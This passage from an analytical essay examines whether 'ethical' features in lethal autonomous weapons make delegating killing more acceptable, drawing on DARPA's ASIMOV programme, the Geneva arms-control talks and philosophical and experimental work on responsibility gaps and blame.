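As a rough estimate, suppose the word "ethical" convinced a quarter of the public that a weapon was safer and more effective, and that this belief reduced their opposition by 21 points, as the favourable scenario did in Horowitz's experiment. Overall opposition would then fall by about 5 points, from 48 to 43 percent. That could decide a close vote in a parliament, but it would not win over a public that was mostly opposed.

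An experiment with about 1,550 people in each group could detect an effect of this size by the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference). Four groups could read about the same drone. Two would learn that it had an "ethical governor" and two that it had a "release filter", and one group in each pair would also learn how often the drone attacked the wrong people. If the word "ethical" raised support only among people who weren't told the error rate, they would be using it as a clue to performance, and governments could correct the impression by publishing test results. If it also raised support among people who knew the error rate, critics would have strong evidence that the label makes a weapon more acceptable than its performance justifies.

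### What the ethics money pays for

Militaries have funded work on ethical weapons for about two decades. The Army's contract with Arkin produced the survey and a prototype governor for simulated drones, but no weapon. In 2008 Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney of California Polytechnic State University wrote a report for the Office of Naval Research on the risks, ethics and design of autonomous military robots. They discussed how engineers might program moral limits into such machines but did not build any. In 2012 the Pentagon's own Defense Science Board complained that the debate about machine morality was a distraction, which suggests that the Pentagon was not counting on this work to win people over.

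In December 2024 DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts for ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). The contractors are to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to act in it. They are building software that generates virtual scenarios of increasing difficulty, which might range from a lone tank in a desert to fighters in a crowded market. DARPA stresses that the programme does not develop weapons or the algorithms that would run them.

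The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". At the start of 2026, DARPA's *ASIMOV* page still listed developing the benchmarks as a future task for the contractors, and it gave no results.

ASIMOV could either support or weaken the worry that the promise of ethical weapons makes it more acceptable to delegate killing. A good benchmark would reveal when a weapon performs worse than its ethical reputation suggests, which would help people who fear that the "ethical" label is empty, but a poor one would give a defence ministry an official score to quote.

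DARPA calls adherence to the commander's intent a key part of the programme. Suppose a commander orders a drone to destroy a bridge at dawn, and the drone detects refugees crossing it. If the benchmark rewards obedience heavily, a drone that bombs the bridge anyway could score fairly well on ethics. The seven contractors include Lockheed Martin, Saab and the research arm of RTX, so arms makers are helping to design the test that their products may later have to pass. DARPA has set up an advisory group on ethical, legal and social questions and says it will make the tools public, which should allow outsiders to catch the worst problems.

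*Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Bartelt, 2026) describes a West Point project called TEELAWS (Training Ethical Employment of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems). Three cadets worked with a company, Perceptronics Solutions, on software that teaches officers to use these weapons responsibly. Students in a philosophy course play tactical games in which they split a mission, such as an ambush, into smaller tasks and decide whether a person or an autonomous weapon should do each one. The software gives each course of action an "ethical score" and identifies the facts that most affected the score.

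The score expresses how confident the software is that an action complies with the laws of war. It uses Bayesian reasoning, which means revising a probability when new information arrives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer is 80 percent sure that a building contains no civilians. Then a sensor reports movement, which happens 30 percent of the time in buildings without civilians and 90 percent of the time in buildings with them. The probability that there are no civilians becomes:

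*(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.57*

The officer should now be only 57 percent sure, and good coaching would explain that the sensor report is the reason. This seems a useful exercise, because people are bad at such calculations. But the software measures legality while its score is labeled ethics, a practice Schwarz criticizes. An attack could score highly even if a decent officer would choose not to make it.

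TEELAWS also fits only part of Schwarz's complaint that people ask how to use these weapons but forget to ask whether to use them. One of the cadets, Boston Graf, said he would very likely use them as an infantry officer, and he hopes every new officer will train with the software. His adviser, Major Grace Ryan, said it led to discussions of how, when "or if" to use such a weapon. The project also leaves the ethical reasoning to the officer, as Asaro and Sharkey would want.

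None of these projects has put a weapon in the field, and none shows that ethics research led a government to approve one. Before TEELAWS, American policy already allowed autonomous weapons on condition that commanders exercise appropriate judgment, and the cadets set out to teach that judgment. Critics could still argue that training makes a decision harder to reverse once thousands of officers have taken the course, but this would be true of training for any weapon.

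### What governments have argued against a treaty

The clearest use of ethical machines as an argument against a ban is still Anderson and Waxman's citation of Arkin. If governments had taken up the argument, it should appear in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which states have held since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Delegates had access to it, because the United Nations published a paper by Arkin alongside an ethical and a military perspective on the weapons.

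The American delegation left machine ethics out of its case. In *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), the United States called the law of war a robust and appropriate framework for regulating all weapons. Its main humanitarian argument came in April 2018, in *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), which lists five ways in which the technology could reduce harm to civilians:

1. Munitions can destroy or disable themselves when they no longer serve a military purpose.
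2. Software can search hours of surveillance video and alert commanders to civilians they had not noticed.
3. Planners can estimate the damage from an attack faster and more often.
4. Weapons that find, track and attack targets automatically can hit them more accurately and with smaller warheads.
5. Robots can reduce the need for soldiers to fire back immediately when they come under attack.

The examples are ordinary military equipment. One is a missile under development, meant to deliver a ten-pound warhead within a metre of its target. Another is a vehicle gun mount that soldiers can program with no-fire zones. The gun mount is an implicit ethical agent on Moor's scale, but the Americans described it as a useful feature and did not mention ethics.

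Several of the points resemble Arkin's. He also argued that robots could hold fire because they do not need to defend themselves, and compared them to driverless cars. The United States (2019) added that the technology could help investigators look into possible violations of the law, much as Arkin had suggested that robots could report crimes. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since anyone arguing for accurate weapons is likely to think of these advantages. The 2018 paper does not cite Arkin or claim that a robot could be more humane than a soldier.

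The American case is weakest where it moves from precision to autonomy. The 2018 paper cites the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived seven years of American attacks until a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. But a person chooses the target of a laser-guided bomb, so the example shows that guidance improves accuracy and is not evidence about whether a machine should choose targets. The American delegation had a better example in the CBU-105, a cluster weapon whose submunitions detect and attack individual tanks, though tanks are among the easiest targets to recognize.

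In August 2018 the US delegation came close to rejecting machine ethics altogether. In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), it said the key issue was making sure that machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. This view treats weapons as tools, which leaves no room for robots that make ethical judgments. Two years later the United States (2020) suggested that the expert group at the talks begin by listing ways to reduce risks to civilians, and offered the same five headings.

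The United States and Russia both consistently opposed a pre-emptive ban, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020), which advises the US Congress. The United States cited humanitarian benefits and the adequacy of existing law, and Russia similarly said the weapons could "ensure the increased accuracy of weapon guidance on military targets".

So the states that resisted a treaty defended delegation by appealing to precision and existing law. This weakens the case for Sharkey's remedy, because removing words like "conscience" from robotics papers would not have changed these statements. It fits Bloomfield and Vurdubakis's argument better, since they criticized the broader habit of describing war as humanitarian and weapons as precise. But the statements show only what the delegations said in public, and they might have opposed a treaty just as firmly without any humanitarian argument.

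Companies have used similar language, as in Athena AI's advertising and the targeting executive's remark about "peace activists". Critics have such claims in mind, and the claims may appeal to buyers who already want faster targeting. But there is no public evidence that an army bought a system because of them, or that advertising with less ethical language would have sold fewer systems.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

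The most important recent test of what governments will accept was the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on a treaty. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of binding rules. The group's director said only about a dozen opposed them, including the United States, Israel and Russia.

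Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, as well as any whose effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. A rule-based governor might help a weapon meet the requirement about understanding, because each decision can be traced to a specific constraint. Weapons that target people would still be prohibited.

According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed negotiations on a rulebook. The convention decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but conceded that people could see the glass as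 half full or half empty.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed over its last two days. Early in the week, most states backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its main parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and someone had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to define, and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a plan to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three.

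Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and blames both Russia and the United States. The Associated Press report carried by ABC News is less pointed, but it also describes obstruction, largely by Russia, and says that both countries want more freedom to develop the weapons. Neither account mentions any country's delegation citing ethical machines. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations, which is hardly an argument about the weapons.

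The outcome is weak evidence of whether delegation has become more acceptable, because the consensus rule meant a few governments could, without persuading anyone, stop a treaty that most of the others wanted. The count of 130 states comes from campaigners, but if it is roughly correct, about two-thirds of the world's governments still want binding rules after almost twenty years of talk about ethical robots, which is evidence against the view that this talk has won governments over.

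### Speed, jamming and price

Militaries also have reasons to delegate that have nothing to do with ethics. Sauer, in *Stopping Killer Robots*, points to the delay between an operator's command and the weapon's response. With a two-second delay, a truck moving at 54 kilometres per hour travels 30 metres before the weapon reacts. A weapon that decides for itself has no such delay. Sauer also lists the argument that robots without fear or stress would show more restraint, but an army that wants to shoot first would want the speed even without that argument.

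Jamming is another strong reason to delegate. The Russian drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia had no remote-control antenna, so it had no link to an operator that could be jammed. Its designers seem to have solved a practical problem cheaply, and nobody has reported that they offered an ethical justification. The Ukrainian drone maker who described the test near Bakhmut stressed how deadly the drones were.

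These are the two best-known cases of autonomous killing, so delegation can evidently go ahead without an ethical label. However, both come from a desperate war in which both sides may have had little patience for objections. They are weaker evidence about a country at peace, where lawyers, legislators and newspapers have time to object.

The two explanations are also partly compatible. Speed, jamming and price explain why an army wants autonomous weapons, while the worry about legitimation concerns the people who might stop the army from getting them. A general could want a drone because it resists jamming and then tell a parliamentary committee that it is ethical. In that case, Fleischman's "ethical smoke-screen" would have helped the drone win approval, even though it was not the reason for building the drone.

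To show this, critics would need a case in which officials wanted an autonomous weapon for its military advantages, hesitated because they doubted its conduct, and then approved it because of an ethical feature that did not justify their confidence. Nobody appears to have documented one. The Pentagon has based its case for these weapons on accuracy, and opponents of a treaty in Geneva had a veto. Surveys do show that a believable promise of fewer mistakes can quickly reverse opinion, so the effect critics fear is plausible in a democracy where public doubts influence policy. If the Pentagon ever uses ASIMOV's benchmarks to approve weapons, its records could show whether officials relied on scores that did not match the weapons' conduct in the field.

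## Does machine ethics weaken human responsibility?

Suppose an official approves an autonomous weapon because it scored well on an ethics benchmark, and the weapon then kills a family by mistake. Somebody ought to answer for those deaths, and critics fear that the weapon's ethical reputation makes this less likely. Their fear is about both who is responsible and whom people blame, and these can differ. An officer who is plainly at fault may escape blame because everyone blames the software, and a junior operator may be blamed for a choice he never made. *Humanity in War*, an article about human control of autonomous weapons, warns of both outcomes.

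Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap", which Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004, for cases where it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for a harm.

### Designer, commander, machine

The best-known argument that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap comes from Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the orders were clear. The AI bombed them for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when an AI does it.

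The designers are at fault if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the machine might attack the wrong people, the army took on that risk by using it. A machine that learns from experience may also make choices its programmers did not encourage and could not foresee. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

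The commander who sent the aircraft seems a better candidate for responsibility, because armies already hold officers responsible for shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts this comparison for existing weapons but thinks it fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence but don't determine what it does.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow assumes that punishment must make the offender suffer in a way we would pity if the offender turned out to be innocent. Nobody would pity a robot for friction in its gears. If engineers built a robot that suffered as people do, a court could try it, but its army would then have to mourn it like a soldier, so there would be little point in sending it in a soldier's place.

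The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes this last step, arguing that punishing a machine could make sense if the machine responded to moral considerations. Moor answered that people can repair or reprogram a robot that behaves badly. Replying to a similar proposal in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) argue that reprogramming may prevent the next atrocity but leaves nobody to answer for the one that has happened.

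Sparrow's conclusion also depends on a premise about just war. He thinks the least an army owes its enemies is that someone accepts responsibility for the decision to kill them. Otherwise, the army treats them like vermin, and their families never learn who killed them or why. He allows for accidents in which nobody is at fault, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

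Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes too many of his own choices for his commander to control him, but understands too little for anyone to punish him fairly. Sparrow expects robots to enter this grey area and doubts that they will ever leave it.

### Why the middle of Moor's scale is the hard case

Responsibility is easy to assign at the bottom of Moor's scale. When a cash machine refuses a withdrawal, nobody thinks it has judged the customer, so complaints go to the bank. At the top, a normal adult answers for her own judgments. An explicit ethical agent, in between, applies rules to the facts, reaches a verdict and may even give its reasons. It therefore looks like a judge, but nobody can hold it accountable if the verdict is wrong.

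How close a weapon comes to Sparrow's grey area depends on how far its choices are outside the control of the people behind it. An ethical governor's choices stay mostly within that control, because investigators of a wrongful attack can trace its decision to a constraint somebody wrote, a number somebody entered, or a sensor reading somebody decided to trust. The robots Don Howard would like to see, which learn moral habits from experience, would come much closer to the grey area. They might create a real responsibility gap, whereas the governor mostly creates the appearance of one.

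Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, distinguishes a weapon that acts without oversight from a fully autonomous weapon, which can examine its own rules and reject them. The simpler weapon is still an extension of the people who use it. Machine learning can put several steps between those people and the attack, which makes it look as if the machine decided and they had no part in it. A fully autonomous weapon might be responsible for its own actions, but it could also turn against its owners, so no army would want it.

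Bellaby uses three tests to decide who is responsible:

- whether a person owed a duty of care to the people harmed
- whether the person knew, or should have known, what might happen
- whether the person helped to cause it

By these tests, programmers bear some responsibility even if they did their job well. The soldier who launches the weapon bears very little, because his part makes almost no difference to what it does. Commanders and the politicians who allowed the weapon bear much more. Bellaby does not treat responsibility as a fixed amount to share out, so holding the politicians responsible does not make the commanders less responsible.

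Bellaby and Sparrow both oppose the weapons and accept that the officer cannot control or predict the machine's particular choices. Sparrow concludes that it would be unfair to hold her responsible for them. Bellaby thinks she is responsible anyway, and that no one should have to carry such a burden.

They disagree about whether a person must control only the launch or also the choice of victim. Everyday cases suggest that controlling the launch is often enough. If a man lets a vicious dog loose in a playground, nobody would accept the excuse that he could not know which child it would bite. But he is guilty because he knew the dog was vicious, and most people would judge an owner less harshly if a gentle dog bit a child without warning.

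Machine ethics may weaken an officer's responsibility when people assure her that the weapon is safe, because she then has a better excuse if it kills the wrong person. The excuse is fair if the assurance rested on good tests. If it did not, much of the responsibility moves to whoever gave the assurance, but it stays with her if she had reason to doubt them.

Another way to fill the gap is to give the machine a share of the responsibility. Peter Asaro suggested in 2006 that responsibility comes in degrees, as it does with children. But according to Hellström's *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots*, Asaro also wrote that the main aim of robot ethics should be a practical one, preventing robots from doing harm. That aim is a good reason not to treat robots as moral agents too early. Blaming a robot that does not care about blame does not prevent harm, and it gives an excuse to the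 people who could have prevented it. Hellström notes that many researchers fear people will blame robots to escape responsibility.

### The chain of command

*Lethal Military Robots* (Royakkers and Olsthoorn, 2018) argues that responsibility normally lies with the commanding officer, even when the robot can learn, because someone always plans the operation, sets its limits and decides to use the robot. A learning robot can find new solutions, but only within the range of actions its designers left open. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* similarly argues that AI, like artillery and strategic bombing before it, puts more distance between those who use force and those who suffer it, but does not change who has to answer for the killing.

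Royakkers and Olsthoorn quote a rule from the political scientist Armin Krishnan. The manufacturer is at fault if the robot goes outside its specified limits, and the commander is at fault if someone uses it where its use is illegal. This rule covers many cases, such as the October 2007 malfunction of a robotic gun in South Africa, which fired five hundred high-explosive rounds that no officer had ordered, killing nine soldiers and seriously injuring fourteen. It does not cover a robot that stays within its specified limits in a lawful operation and still mistakes a farmer for a fighter.

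Sparrow does not hold designers responsible if they have admitted the robot's limitations. Royakkers and Olsthoorn disagree, and think it may be wrong to put a robot with such limitations on the battlefield at all. They want safety rules like those for industrial robots, and laws that make manufacturers liable. They also report that militaries seldom hold designers responsible for accidents caused by poor design.

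They still expect some gaps to remain, and cite Müller, who thinks that rare killings with nobody responsible do not justify a ban if everyone took due care. Hellström similarly argues that societies accept traffic deaths for which nobody is held responsible because they value driving. The comparison is weaker for war, since people at risk on the roads also use them, while villagers at risk from an enemy's drones do not benefit from them.

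Royakkers and Olsthoorn worry most about the operator, and they think an ethical governor could make the operator's position worse. They draw on the engineer Mary Cummings's idea that such software can form a "moral buffer" between operators and their actions, letting operators tell themselves that the machine decided. They conclude that if the governor decides what happens and the operator only watches, nobody can reasonably hold the operator responsible any longer.

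This claim concerns actual responsibility, not only appearances, and it seems too strong. An operator who can still stop an attack has a duty to look at what he is attacking. Royakkers and Olsthoorn themselves cite the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, who thinks an operator can be negligent if he relies on such a system without checking the facts. Their claim is more plausible when the operator has two seconds per target and no picture of it, but then the army that gave him that job is responsible, whether or not the software includes ethical reasoning.

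### What a signature is worth

Arkin's answer to the responsibility gap was the responsibility advisor, which makes an operator accept responsibility by name before each mission. Champagne and Tonkens think this misses Sparrow's problem, because Arkin keeps the robot under such close control that human responsibility is never in doubt, and Sparrow was asking about robots without that control. Their philosophical objection is right, but an army would be quite happy to avoid the problem by keeping its robots under close control. A more practical difficulty is that the advisor assigns responsibility to the operator, while Bellaby thinks the soldier who launches the weapon is among the least responsible.

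Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility. A high-ranking military or political figure would agree in advance to answer for everything the robots do, including what nobody could predict, in return for the prestige of the office. They admit that blaming someone who did not cause a harm is normally scapegoating, but argue that informed consent makes it fair. They say the army should not use the robots if nobody is willing to sign. They do not endorse the weapons.

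Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard made a similar proposal in 2022, which they called a "moral gambit". According to *A Moral Bind?* (Chomanski 2023), the people who design or deploy the weapon accept responsibility beforehand for effects they cannot foresee. They must do so willingly, understand the system well, and work in an institution that audits its weapons and makes amends for mistakes. Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons. That limit makes sense, because an officer may risk her own career on a machine, but using a lethal weapon also risks the lives of people who never agreed to the gambit.

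If a signer cannot predict a machine's choices, whether her signature means anything depends on what she cannot predict. Suppose realistic tests have shown that 2 in every 1,000 attacks hit someone they should not, and she signs for 500 attacks. She cannot say which attack will go wrong, but she can expect about one to, and the chance of at least one is about 63 percent (1 − 0.998^500). If one does, she has accepted a known risk, much as an artillery officer does, and it seems fair to hold her responsible for it.

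If nobody has tested the weapon in that kind of city, or if it has kept learning since the tests, she has no such figure. Her signature then shows only that she is willing to take the blame. That might make her more careful about when she uses the weapon, but it does not give the victims' families what Sparrow thinks they deserve. They would know who was responsible, but she could not tell them why the weapon had attacked.

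A signature also does little to secure responsibility unless the signer faces consequences, and Chomanski doubts that there would be any. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and seven children. The Pentagon first said the strike was necessary to stop an Islamic State attack, but admitted in September that it was a tragic mistake. An investigation found no violation of the law, and in December the defence secretary accepted the advice of two senior commanders to punish nobody. Chomanski also quotes an Amnesty International report on Afghanistan, which found that American commanders decide whether their own subordinates go to trial and have little reason to pursue these cases.

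In Kabul, people chose the target, and software with ethical features played no reported part. If an army punishes nobody in such a case, it seems unlikely to punish an officer for a machine's choice that she could not foresee. One strike and one report about one army do not prove this, but I know of no reason to expect harsher punishment when a machine makes the choice.

Chomanski also sees the opposite danger, that officers might refuse to use weapons that would have saved lives if a signature did carry real penalties. He compares this to the US Food and Drug Administration, where reviewers in the early 1980s were ready to approve a new form of insulin after four months. A supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

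Sign-off rules could discourage officers from using weapons with ethical checks. If an officer has to sign for a missile with a red-cross detector because it counts as a novel AI system, but not for the same missile without the detector, she has a reason to choose the one that cannot recognize a hospital. An army could avoid this by requiring the same signature for both.

### A hospital that the check misses

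Suppose a commander orders a missile strike on a building her planners believe is a militia headquarters. The building became a hospital two weeks earlier, and the staff painted a red crescent on the roof. The missile carries a check like MinAI, which can only veto strikes. Ash from a nearby fire covers part of the emblem, so the check does not recognize it, and the missile kills twelve patients.

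People picked the building, which was a hospital, and the detector only failed to cancel the strike. It is therefore natural to start with those people when assigning responsibility. Bellaby's tests give different results depending on what they did.

| What happened before the strike | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| The planners skipped their usual inquiries because the missile had a detector | The planners, and the commander if she let them |
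| The manufacturer knew that ash defeats the detector and kept quiet | Mainly the manufacturer |
| The manufacturer gave a clear warning, and the commander relied on the detector anyway | Mainly the commander |
| An officer made the detector less sensitive, to reduce false alarms | That officer, and whoever approved the change |
| Everyone took reasonable care | Perhaps nobody |

In the last row, it may be unfair to blame anyone for the death. But the check did not create this gap in responsibility, because the same missile without a detector would have hit the same hospital. The death is one of the accidents that Sparrow accepts as inevitable. In the row about the planners, the check contributed to the deaths by making the planners careless, but they were just as responsible as before. They might well feel less responsible, since they had trusted a device that was supposed to protect hospitals.

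Criminal law assigns blame more narrowly than morality does. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) explains that an accident involving AI is not a war crime if nobody acted with intent or knowledge. A court might therefore acquit even careless planners. Heller replies that the law treats a human soldier's honest mistake the same way, so such gaps matter only if autonomous weapons widen them. A veto-only check on a missile aimed by people does not seem to widen them.

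Now suppose the commander sent an autonomous weapon to search a district for militia headquarters, and it selected the hospital by itself. She is responsible for choosing the district and the type of target, and for deciding to trust the weapon there. If those decisions were all reasonable, there is a responsibility gap, because nobody chose to attack this building and nobody can explain to the families why it seemed a good target. Jai Galliott, one of MinAI's designers, thinks the gap does not justify a ban. In Galliott and Forge, he complains that people often stretch the conditions for holding someone responsible too far. Whether or not he is right, the gap comes from delegating the choice of target to the weapon, and it would exist with or without the detector.

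The detector matters more after an attack, when a spokesman can truthfully say that the weapon carried a device to protect hospitals and that the device failed. The public may then hear about a faulty machine rather than the commander who sent the weapon into a city.

### Whom people blame

Hellström predicted in 2012 that people will assign more moral responsibility to robots as the robots gain autonomous power, his term for how much a machine can do, sense and decide on its own. A landmine acts without help but has very little autonomous power, because it can only explode.

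He based the prediction on a few earlier experiments. Friedman and Millett found that 21 percent of participants held a computer morally responsible for errors such as giving patients too much radiation. In an experiment by Kim and Hinds, people blamed a delivery robot more when it decided for itself whether to continue than when it asked a person first. They blamed it less when it explained its behaviour. The ethical governor both decides and explains, so Kim and Hinds's results suggest opposite effects on how much people would blame it. Neither experiment involved a weapon.

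In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz used a scenario closer to war. They gave 720 people online a story based on a film, in which the military is about to kill terrorists preparing a suicide bombing when a child enters the area the missile would hit. The commanders have approved the strike. Depending on the version, a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI either launches the missile or cancels the strike. Participants said whether the decision was morally wrong and how much blame the pilot or machine deserved.

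Many participants rejected the idea that a machine could be a moral agent at all. Going by their written explanations, this was true of 51 percent of those who read about the drone and 29 percent of those who read about the AI. Malle and colleagues left them out of the analysis and noted that most of them gave the machine little or no blame. Among the rest, these shares called the decision wrong:

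| Decision | Human pilot | Drone or AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the strike | 26% | 20% |
| Launched the missile | 15% | 28% |

The ratings of blame followed the same pattern, though the differences between pilot and machine were small. In two follow-up studies, with 549 and 556 people, about 80 percent or more thought that the missile should be launched, whether the pilot or the machine was deciding. People therefore expected the same conduct from both but judged them differently afterwards. Malle and colleagues think that participants saw the pilot as under orders, which excused him for launching and made it worse to refuse, while a machine seemed to stand outside the chain of command. Reviewing such research in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Malle and Scheutz (2021) also report that people impose the same norms on humans and machines.

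In the last study, Malle and colleagues called the drone "autonomous" only the first time they mentioned it, and the difference in blame between drone and pilot was no longer statistically significant. This bears on the legitimation worry because it hints that a single word can change how people assign blame. However, the original difference was small enough to disappear by chance.

When a strike was cancelled, people were more willing to condemn a pilot than a machine, which supports the case for a check that can only veto strikes. A pilot who expects this blame may launch against his better judgment, while a missile that aborts by itself spares him the choice and most of the criticism. Shifting blame from people to machines is harmful when someone has killed wrongly, but it could save lives when the blame is for not killing.

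Malle and colleagues asked only about the pilot or machine that made the final decision, so their results don't show whether the commanders above them would have escaped blame. Kneer and Christen (2024) come closer to that question in *Responsibility gaps and retributive dispositions*. They gave people in the United States, Japan and Germany a case based on Sparrow's example of the bombing of surrendering soldiers. Participants were quite willing to hold the autonomous weapon morally responsible, an idea Sparrow found hard to take seriously, and they partly excused the humans who had worked with it.

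The people who use the systems may excuse themselves too. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions*, an experiment from Belgium's military academy, participants made morally difficult decisions with no AI, with an AI that gave aggressive advice, or with one that gave cautious advice. They reported feeling less responsible with either AI. This is perhaps the best evidence for the "moral buffer", because the cautious AI most resembles an ethical check and had the same effect as the aggressive one. However, an indirect measure showed that participants felt more in control of their actions when the decision was a moral one. Feeling less responsible also doesn't necessarily mean behaving less responsibly.

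These experiments compared people with machines, more autonomy with less, and bold advice with cautious advice, but none described a machine as ethical. People might blame such a machine more than an ordinary one because they expect more of it, or less because they assume it had a good reason. Either could reduce the blame placed on the commander.

Researchers could test this by adapting the comparison of an "ethical governor" with a "release filter" and adding a weapon that has no check. Every participant would read that the weapon had killed twelve patients, as in the story of the missed hospital, and then rate the blame that the machine, the operator, the commander, the manufacturer and the minister each deserved. The ratings for the last four matter most to the critics' argument, because extra blame for the machine alone would not protect the people responsible. If the governor reduced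 those four ratings more than the filter did, compared with the weapon that has no check, the label would be protecting them, since the commander had made the same decision in both versions.
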